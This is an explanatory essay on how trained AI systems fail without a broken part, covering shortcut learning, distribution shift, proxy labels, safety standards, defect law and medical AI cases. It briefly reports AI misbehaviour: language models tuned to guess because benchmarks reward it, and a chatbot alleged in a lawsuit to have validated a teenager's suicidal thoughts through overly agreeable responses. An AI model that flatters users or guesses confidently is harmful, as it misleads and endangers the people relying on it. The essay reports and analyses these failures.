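# Malfunction and failure as trained: how defects are defined in learned systems

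## How a trained system can fail with no broken part

A learned system is a product whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model fitted to data. Examples include driver-assistance software, chatbots, programs that rank social media posts and some medical software. When an ordinary machine injures someone, investigators usually look for a broken part, such as a cracked axle, a stuck valve or a wrong line of code. But a learned system can injure someone even when every sensor, chip and file is in order and the model does what its training shaped it to do. Engineers, regulators, accident boards and courts must then judge the product without a broken part as evidence, and they disagree about what to look for instead.

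### How engineers train a model

An imaginary fruit packer wants a machine that removes bruised apples. A camera photographs each apple on a conveyor belt, a neural network uses the photograph to estimate the chance of a bruise as a number between 0 and 1, and a jet of air knocks away any apple that scores above 0.5. Nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out bruises from the brightness of a few million pixels, so the engineers collect 20,000 photographs, each of which a worker has labeled "bruised" or "sound".

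A neural network is a large formula built from layers of simple units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights, and these settle what the network does with a photograph. They start out random, so at first the output is noise. To improve them the engineers need a training objective, the numerical score that training pushes the model to improve. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an expression that takes large values when the model does badly and small values when it does well. A common choice for a task like this one is the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A bruised apple that the network rates at 0.3 costs 1.20; at 0.9 the same apple would cost only 0.11. The objective is the average over all n photographs:

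L(w) = (1/n) × Σ −ln pᵢ(w)

Here w are the weights, and pᵢ(w) is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct label of photograph i. The training algorithm computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

The engineers keep some photographs out of training and use them as a test. If the network does well on these, they freeze the weights, save them in a file, load the file into the machine and sell it. A chatbot takes longer to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, describes three stages before release and updates: pre-training on an immense collection of examples; post-training, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones; and a stage in which they connect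 the model to filters, web access and a chat interface. The basic step is still to adjust weights to improve a score. In the apple procedure, the algorithm works on pixels, labels and an average penalty, without any reference to bruises as such, and any weights that lower the penalty will do.

### Four things that can come apart

Rudner and Toner separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the stand-in that the designer actually builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). It is worth adding the written document that customers and regulators read, because a training objective is not the same thing as a promise about a product. For the apple sorter the four are:

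- What people wanted. The owner wants no customer to bite into a bad apple, and little good fruit thrown away.
- What the specification states. The contract requires the machine to reject 95% of apples with a bruise wider than a centimetre.
- What the objective and data rewarded. Training lowered the average penalty on 20,000 particular photographs with particular labels.
- What the model learned. The final weights carry out some rule, and nobody wrote it.

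The contract can leave a gap by omitting something the owner wants. This contract never mentions rot, so a machine that passes an apple with a rotten core and unbruised skin still meets it in full. Safety engineers call this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that the limits of a function or its specification cause harm with no fault present. The other gaps, between the contract and the training and between the training and the learned rule, occur only in learned systems. They are easiest to see when the sorter goes wrong.

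### Four ways for the apple sorter to fail

Suppose a failing disk alters part of the weight file, and the machine starts to pass bruised apples. It is no longer running the network that the engineers tested, which they can prove by comparing the file with the master copy. A machine of the same model in the next shed still works well. This is a malfunction, meaning a departure from what the product was built or specified to do.

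Suppose the file is intact, but the shed begins to pack russets, apples with naturally brown, rough skin. The training photographs showed only smooth red and green fruit, and the machine rejects many sound russets. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Which gap this falls into depends on the contract. If the contract specified a sorter for every kind of apple, the engineers collected data too narrow for their own specification. If it listed only three smooth varieties, either the contract did not cover what the owner needed or the owner is using the machine outside its limits.

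Or suppose that the workers who took the training photographs put a small blue sticker on every bruised apple to keep the piles from getting mixed up. A network can bring its penalty close to zero by detecting blue stickers, which is much easier than detecting bruises. The test photographs came from the same session and show the same stickers, so the test score is very high. Apples on the belt have no stickers, so the network lets the bruised ones through. The sticker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

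*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The bruise rule and the sticker rule earn the same score, so the objective could not favor one over the other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that this situation is common. One training procedure can return many models that test equally well but behave very differently in use. Chance may decide which of them training produces, because the outcome depends partly on the random weights from which training starts, as Shah, Varma and colleagues point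 out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

A trained system can also fail when its objective is correct. Shah and colleagues trained a software agent in a grid game where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected the agent but were worth no points. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so gathering shields helped the agent's score. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

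The last failure comes from the choice of labels. Labelling 20,000 photographs by hand is slow, so the shed uses its sales records and counts any apple that sold below a certain price as bruised. Price is a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in training in place of the one people care about. Because price also depends on size, some large bruised apples are labelled sound and some small sound ones are labelled bruised. The network learns to predict price well, and ten times as much data would improve those predictions without making it any better at finding bruises. Amazon once built a tool to rate job applicants from their résumés and trained it on people the company had hired. According to Rudner and Toner, its engineers found after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

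A faulty scoring rule can do the same damage as a faulty label. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Developers who tune their models to such tests get models that guess. The earlier stage of training contributes too. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model, before post-training, will invent answers to at least a fifth of questions about birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes and nothing in the model is broken.

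The russets, the stickers and the price label all lead to failure as trained, meaning a harmful output from a model that runs correctly and behaves as its data and objective shaped it to. Of the four cases, only the corrupted file is a malfunction.

### Malfunction, defect and probable cause

A defect is a legal or regulatory finding that a product is not as safe as the applicable test requires. Calling something a malfunction or a failure as trained does not imply that finding. A disk that fails after fifteen years in a damp shed has malfunctioned, but perhaps nobody would call the machine defective. A court might well find a defect in a sorter that learned to rely on stickers, even though it did not malfunction. Accident boards use "probable cause" for a statement of why an accident happened, which they make to prevent other accidents, not to assign liability. The cause can be a tired driver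 or a badly marked road as well as a machine.

Usage is looser than this. Even "error", "fault" and "failure" lack consistent meanings across engineering standards, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* grouped reliability problems, bias and loss of control as ways AI malfunctions and causes harm that users did not intend. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objected that the phrase leaves out whose intentions count. A user may be unable to foresee such a failure, but once a pattern is known the developer can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing it. The objection has force because "malfunction" ordinarily suggests bad luck, and the price label failure was not bad luck.

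### What depends on the label

If a reporting rule covers only malfunctions, the shed would have to report the bad disk but could leave out a whole season of bruised apples that the sticker rule let through. Recalls, in which manufacturers formally announce and remedy a safety defect, raise the same difficulty. The sticker rule is in every machine of that model, so correcting it takes more than the visit to one shed that a corrupted file would require.

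Legal liability can depend on the same distinction. US product law separates a manufacturing defect, in which one unit or batch departs from the normal process, from a design defect, which every unit shares. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) briefly defines both. Each kind of claim has featured in a trial over Autopilot, the Tesla system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2023, survivors of a California crash argued that a manufacturing defect had made the car swerve off the road, and the jury sided with Tesla (Fortune, 2023). In August 2025, a jury in another case awarded $242 million against the company. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the main theories in that case concerned design. They held that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it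 was meant for and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. The contrast only suggests that the type of defect mattered, because in the California case Tesla also disputed that Autopilot was on and contended that the driver had been drinking.

The diagnosis also decides the repair.

| What went wrong | Machines affected | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weight file | One | Copy the master file back |
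| New variety | Every machine that meets russets | Photograph and label russets, then retrain; or keep russets off the belt |
| Sticker in the photographs | All | Take new photographs without stickers, retrain, and test on fruit from the belt |
| Price as the label | All | Have people label bruises, then retrain |

Engineers would often like to repair only the part of a network that causes a fault, since retraining a large model is expensive and may not fix the problem. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) uses a toy example to show why this is hard. A robot moves at one metre per second towards a person two metres away. Inside its network, a hazard detector detects the person and would trigger braking, but a suppressor blocks the brakes while a task is under way, and the robot comes within 30 centimetres of the person after 1.7 seconds. If the suppressor is disabled, the robot brakes,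 but a separate component then speeds it up again to reach its target, and it comes within 30 centimetres after 3.3 seconds. A repair therefore has to deal with both components. Ko reports no experiment on a real robot, but notes that with any real robot, investigators would have no known answer to check their diagnosis against, because nobody has planted a fault in a naturally trained model.

### Whether "it worked as designed" settles the matter

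In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode struck the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation and closed it without finding a defect or "any incidents in which the systems did not perform as designed" (NHTSA 2017). Manufacturers at the time designed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions. The chip behind the Tesla's camera classified vehicles using a large dataset of their rear ends, and according to a footnote in NHTSA's report, the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset.

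NHTSA did not rely on the system's stated limits alone. It also examined how the car kept drivers engaged, and wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Still, there is a reasonable argument for not treating harm beyond the stated limits as a defect. Every product has limits, and Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. Widening the limits also has drawbacks. An earlier research project that NHTSA quotes had warned that braking for crossing traffic could mean more unnecessary braking. And if every harm beyond the stated limits counted as a defect, makers would be liable for whatever their customers tried.

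The opposing view is that the phrase only moves the inquiry to the design. The maker chooses the limits, and if it could end an investigation by meeting its own specification, it would have good reason to write a modest one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, examined the same crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It named the automation's "operational design" as a contributing factor because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. NHTSA later examined a similar question, whether Autopilot undermines the driver's supervision, in an investigation that it upgraded in 2022.

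Plaintiffs have since used the same claim as an accusation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the maker of ChatGPT in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that the chatbot "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most harmful thoughts. Fortune (2025) reported that the suit also denies that the death was "a glitch or unforeseen edge case". A newer suit over another death, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that the chatbot performed as OpenAI "intended". These allegations are not findings, and "intended" is a stronger claim than "designed". The Carrier complaint itself records that OpenAI announced in the spring of 2025 that it was withdrawing one update because of "overly agreeable responses", which suggests that training had produced some behaviour the company did not want.

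Much of the disagreement is about what "designed" means for a product whose behaviour nobody programmed directly. The apple sorter with the sticker rule worked as designed if its design is the data, objective and tests the engineers chose, but not if its design is what they intended, even though no part broke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do, and the shed's engineers could fairly say that they never chose the sticker rule. But they did choose to photograph the apples with the stickers on and to test the machine on pictures from the same afternoon.

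## What engineers mean by fault, malfunction and insufficiency

In 1980 two groups of computer engineers formed a joint committee to agree on what words such as "fault" and "failure" mean. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the definitions that grew from its work. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

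In the imaginary apple sorter with the corrupted weight file, the altered numbers are the fault. The fault stays dormant until the sorter receives a photograph whose result they change. The network then computes 0.2 instead of the correct 0.9, which is the error. If no later step catches the error, a bruised apple goes into the box, which is the failure. For the packing line as a whole, the sorter's failure is in turn a fault. In this vocabulary, "malfunction" refers to some failures and "defect" to some faults, so "defect" does not imply any legal finding.

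A system delivers correct service when it carries out its function, which is what people intend it to do. The written specification only describes that function. A sorter that lets rotten apples through can meet its specification and still fail, and Avižienis and colleagues call the gap in the specification a specification fault. Because people may notice such a fault only through the harm it does, Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They also count some deliberate choices by developers as faults, such as those made to save money, and note that often nobody recognises these as faults until the system misbehaves.

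A maker who accepts these definitions cannot settle the matter by showing that the product met its specification. But the definitions also make it rather easy to accuse the maker, because after an accident almost anyone will say that the system should have avoided it.

### Which weight is the fault?

The chain is harder to apply inside a trained network. Shrink the sorter that learned to look for blue stickers to three adjustable numbers:

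score = σ(6s + 0.5b − 3), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here s is 1 if the photograph shows a sticker, b is 1 if the apple has a bruise, and each is 0 otherwise. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the training photographs, every bruised apple has a sticker and scores 0.97, while a sound apple scores 0.05. Apples on the belt have no stickers, so a bruised one scores 0.08, far below the 0.5 that sets off the air jet.

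Raising the 0.5 to 6 would raise that apple's score to 0.95. Raising the −3 to −0.2 instead would also work, since the bruised apple would then score 0.57 and a sound one 0.45. Either repair would still classify every training photograph correctly. The 6 may also be at fault, because once the sticker term was that large, the penalty was already small and raising the 0.5 would have reduced it only slightly. None of the three numbers departs from its correct value, because nobody ever specified correct values. The master copy, which helped with the corrupted file, doesn't help here because it holds the same numbers. A real network may have millions of weights and many more possible repairs, some of which would worsen its answers on other apples.

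The words "adjudged or hypothesized" let an investigator place the fault earlier in the causal chain. Burton (2022) does this in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, where limits in the training data or the network's architecture cause an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate, the system may act unsafely. On this account, the fault in the sticker sorter lies in the photography session, and the weights only carry its effects. That seems right when somebody could easily have taken the photographs differently, but it is less satisfying when the data lack something only because it is rare.

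### Accidents among components that all work

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, introduces System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the *STPA Handbook*. This method of finding hazards considers faulty components, but also accidents in which components interact unsafely although none has failed. The *STPA Primer* contrasts these "component interaction accidents" with the component failures that older methods, based on reliability theory, aim to prevent.

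Suppose the sorter's camera sits 30 centimetres before the air jet and the belt runs at one metre per second, so engineers set the jet to fire 0.3 seconds after the photograph. The belt's specification allows speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. If the foreman runs it at that speed, a bruised apple travels 45 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, and the jet hits whatever is 15 centimetres behind it. The jet misses because the machine has no rule tying the delay to the belt's speed. The camera, network, belt and jet all met their specifications, and a more reliable version of any of them would not have prevented the miss.

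Avižienis and colleagues would presumably call the missing rule a specification fault, so this disagreement is partly about words. In practice, an investigator who expects a broken component starts by taking the components apart, while one who follows Leveson starts by asking what the whole system had to prevent and why it did not. A weakness of Leveson's approach is that investigators can name a rule that would have prevented any accident after it happens, but this does not show that the designers should have thought of the rule.

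### Two standards for the same jolt

Carmakers have two standards for these problems, both from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, concerns risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction that a system that senses its surroundings can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and that this is particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO 21448 uses the ISO 26262 definition of "hazard", with "hazardous" in place of "malfunctioning".

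One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. A short circuit could cause the same braking, but engineers would handle it under the other standard.

| | Short circuit, under ISO 26262 | Misread sign, under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The intended function is safe | The intended function may itself be hazardous |
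| Cause | A fault makes the system deviate from that function | A functional insufficiency, here poor recognition of signs |
| What sets it off | The electrical fault | A triggering condition, here the circumstances in which the system misreads the sign |
| What engineers do | Avoid the fault or control its effects | Improve the function, restrict its use or hand control to the driver |
| What they must show | No unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour | No unreasonable risk in known scenarios or in ones nobody has yet identified |

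A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, as when nobody listed an uncommon road sign that the car later encounters. It can also be a performance limitation, as when a sensor's range is too short.

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which US vehicle defect law treats separately as a legal question. The standard calls misuse direct when the driver helps to trigger the hazardous behaviour, for example by switching on a highway function in a city, where the car then runs a stop sign. Misuse is indirect when the driver does not trigger the behaviour but is unable to correct it, for example after falling asleep while supervising. The standard excludes deliberate alterations and use with intent to harm.

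The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. It also defines intended behaviour as what the developer regards as normal given the known limits of the technology. A car that brakes late because its camera cannot see far enough may therefore be behaving as intended, in ISO's sense. ISO 21448 still requires engineers to show that the intended function does not leave an unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and engineers cannot measure that on a test track.

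### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. Engineers handle an AI system's malfunctions with modified parts of ISO 26262, and its functional insufficiencies with an extended version of ISO 21448 that includes a model of how errors arise from their root causes. Much of the new material concerns data. A training set gets its own safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance, much as a physical part would. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they do not need to understand a traffic situation, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge.

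ISO does not state how good a network or its data must be. It considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements, so it gives principles that makers can use to build a safety argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this procedure begins too late, because it presupposes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

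ISO is already working on a replacement. In October 2026 it registered two projects for a full international standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. The scope of the 2024 document, as ISO summarises it, lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. The scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors", and whether that term distinguishes the three will depend on the definitions in Part 1.

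### Bugs without a complete specification

Programmers find bugs by comparing what a program does with what it should do. Zhang, Harman and colleagues kept that comparison in their 2020 survey of machine-learning testing, defining a bug as any imperfection in the data, the training code or the underlying software that makes the actual conditions differ from the required ones. But the required conditions are hard to specify because, as Burton points out, nobody can list the right output for every possible input except in trivial applications. Even for "detect a pedestrian in the road", engineers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the car must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

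Burton writes the requirement as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A states the assumptions about the circumstances, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. Since nobody can check this for every possible input, engineers fall back on a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, a chosen minimum. A single wrong output no longer violates the requirement. The probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads. Nobody knows this exactly, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation.

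In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) derives an example requirement for a network from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, the number of video frames that show each sign, and the car's stopping distance. The network must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. One missed frame is therefore an error of a kind and frequency that the maker allowed for before release, whereas a detection rate of 94% breaches the requirement.

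If 20 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that always recognises 19 of them but never the twentieth also averages 95%, and the car may drive straight past that sign. Burton's remedy is to limit the pattern of errors as well as their number, for instance by capping consecutive misses or requiring equal error rates across types of object. Hawkins also notes that developers must report known insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. This helps only with insufficiencies that somebody has found. Others are discovered on the road, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists these among the sources from which engineers should derive safety requirements, so what counts as a bug can change after the car is sold.

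### Whether software can malfunction at all

In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), the philosophers Floridi, Fresco and Primiero distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it sometimes does not, or never can, do what it is for, like a kettle that will not boil water. It misfunctions when it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects, like a kettle that boils water but gives the cook electric shocks. The philosophers argue that software, meaning the program itself and not a particular copy on a particular machine, cannot dysfunction and can misfunction only in a limited sense. A kettle can fall short of a good design because it is worn or badly assembled. If a program cannot do its job, its design is flawed, and every copy shares the flaw.

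The point about copies also applies to learned models, since every apple sorter in the series has the same weights. The point about design applies less well, because the data, objective and architecture that engineers design do not fully determine what the model will do. The random starting weights matter too. An unlucky training run is like a bad mould from which a factory casts every kettle, though one can reply that the engineers inspected the mould and chose to use it.

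Dysfunction and misfunction are also hard to separate in detectors. If engineers lower the score at which a network reports a stop sign, it will miss fewer signs and report more that are not there. The missed signs look like a dysfunction and the false alarms like a misfunction, but changing one setting reduces one and increases the other. Hawkins sets limits on both, since a car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind.

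### A detector that has never seen a moose

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an explanation of ISO/PAS 8800 by the certification company UL Solutions, gives the example of a detector whose training data lacked one kind of animal. If that animal were a moose, the detector could report an empty road when a moose was ahead, and the car would not brake, even though the camera, chip and weight file were all in order.

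An engineer using only ISO 26262 finds no malfunction to record, unless she treats the gap in the data as a systematic fault. Under ISO 21448, she can identify the moose as the triggering condition and classify the insufficiency. If the specification listed the animals to detect and left out moose, the specification was insufficient, which is how UL Solutions classifies its example. If the specification required the car to detect all large animals, the detector's performance was insufficient. With ISO/PAS 8800, she can trace the problem back to the dataset requirements.

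Avižienis and colleagues could call the collision a failure and the omission a fault that arose in development, though they could not locate the fault in the network. Someone trained in Leveson's method would also ask why nothing else prevented the collision, such as radar, a lower speed at dusk or an alert driver. Floridi and his co-authors would say that the program did not dysfunction.

If the assumptions in Burton's contract cover only the listed kinds of object, a road with a moose on it falls outside them, and the contract is satisfied whatever the detector does. The collision would not change the measured failure rate. If the assumptions cover every animal, the missed frames count as errors, but there may be too few to make the detector fail its acceptance criterion.

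ISO 21448 comes closest to answering the separate question of whether the maker should have collected pictures of moose, because it requires engineers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and set test targets to match. ISO notes that those targets depend on the market, so the same car with the same weights could meet them in Florida but not in Sweden.

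## Distribution shift and learned shortcuts

A car's object detector trained without images of moose might work for years in Florida and fail in its first month in Sweden, where the car encounters different situations, or the same ones more or less often.

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x with correct answer y in the situations that supplied the training data, and Q(x, y) for the same probability in use. The model's answer is f(x), and the loss ℓ is the penalty for that answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the expected loss is just the error rate. Under the training distribution it is

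R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

and under the deployment distribution it is

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

where both sums run over every possible pair of input and answer. Training lowers R_P, at least approximately, and a test on held-out examples estimates it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* treats a good result on such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on further data from P. The contract does not cover Q.

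Both sums contain the same losses and differ only in how much each loss counts. If moose never appear in the training scenes, P is zero for every moose scene, and the detector can miss all of them without raising R_P. Rare scenes cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose moose appear in 1 of every 10,000 training scenes and 1 of every 100 scenes in use, and the detector misses every moose but makes no other mistake. Then R_P is only 0.01%, but R_Q is 1%.

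To get a guarantee, engineers have to assume something about how P and Q are related. They might assume that no situation is more than k times as common in use as in training. Each term of R_Q is then at most k times the matching term of R_P, so

R_Q(f) ≤ k × R_P(f)

In the moose example, k is 100, and the detector does as badly as the limit allows. But engineers can check k only if they know how often each situation arises where the car will drive. If one of those situations is missing from the training distribution, no value of k is large enough.

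### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or the apple shed starts to pack russets. The right answer for any given picture stays the same, but the model now has to handle kinds of pictures for which it had little or no training data.

Sometimes an outcome becomes more or less common, while cases with and without it look the same as before. Suppose a detector flags 90% of X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. In a hospital where 34% of X-rays show pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where 1% do, only 8% are. The detector is equally good at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without it in both hospitals, but a doctor who trusts its alarms will be wrong far more often in the second.

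The relation between input and outcome can also change, so that the same input requires a different answer. A hospital patient's high temperature suggested different illnesses in 2019 and in April 2020.

These categories overlap, since a change in the prevalence of pneumonia also changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Separating them is still useful because they need different repairs. New kinds of input need new training examples, while a change in prevalence may need only a different alarm threshold. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the old labels may be misleading and someone has to collect new ones.

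Medical researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC always compares one patient of each kind, so a difference in how common the disease is cannot by itself explain why a model's AUC is lower at one hospital than at another.

### From 95% to 50%

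Suppose half the apples in the training photographs are bruised. Workers put blue stickers on the bruised ones but make occasional mistakes, so the sticker agrees with the correct label in 95% of cases. Later, a grower starts putting a blue brand sticker on half of all his apples, bruised or not. The sticker now agrees with the correct label for only 50% of the apples on the belt, so the accuracy of a model that relies on the sticker alone falls from 95% to 50%, even though the model has not changed.

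Training can favor a shortcut even when a more reliable cue is available. Suppose the brown patch on the skin gives the right answer for 92% of apples, both in the photographs and on the belt. A model that used only the patch would score three points lower on the test than one that used only the sticker. If the two cues make their mistakes independently, the best way to combine them gives each a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its accuracy in training. The weights are 2.94 for the sticker and 2.44 for the patch. When the cues disagree, the model follows the sticker, so it gives the same yes-or-no answers as the sticker alone. It therefore does no better on the test and also falls to 50% on the belt.

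The brand stickers are a distribution shift, and the model's reliance on stickers is a shortcut. A model that used only the brown patch would have stayed at 92% under the same shift.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their neural network learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token on the scans. After training on NIH and Mount Sinai images, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

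The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. With that difference, a program that ranks patients by hospital alone scores 0.861. The network scored 0.805 when tested only on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 when tested only on NIH patients. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

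To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates contributed to the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
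| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on images from its training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network did better on images from its training hospitals but no better on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Even so, the experimenters changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, and the performance gap grew and shrank with it. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a poor score at a new hospital.

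Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

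DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models generalised no better, so the network's complexity was probably not the cause. The label "COVID-19" might have meant different things in the two collections, since published images tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Finally, they swapped the left/right markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with a marker typical of the positive images and fell with one typical of the negative images. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect.

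A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. The COVID-19 networks relied partly on patient positioning, which also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish collection. Zech and colleagues give the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show the tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network that relies on the tubes could do well on every hospital's archive and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

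### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

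Epic had developed the model on other hospitals' patients, but University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy Michigan measured to different definitions of sepsis, not to distribution shift. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, added that Epic was not wrong in its analysis and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. On this account, the gap would have appeared even if Michigan's patients had been just like Epic's.

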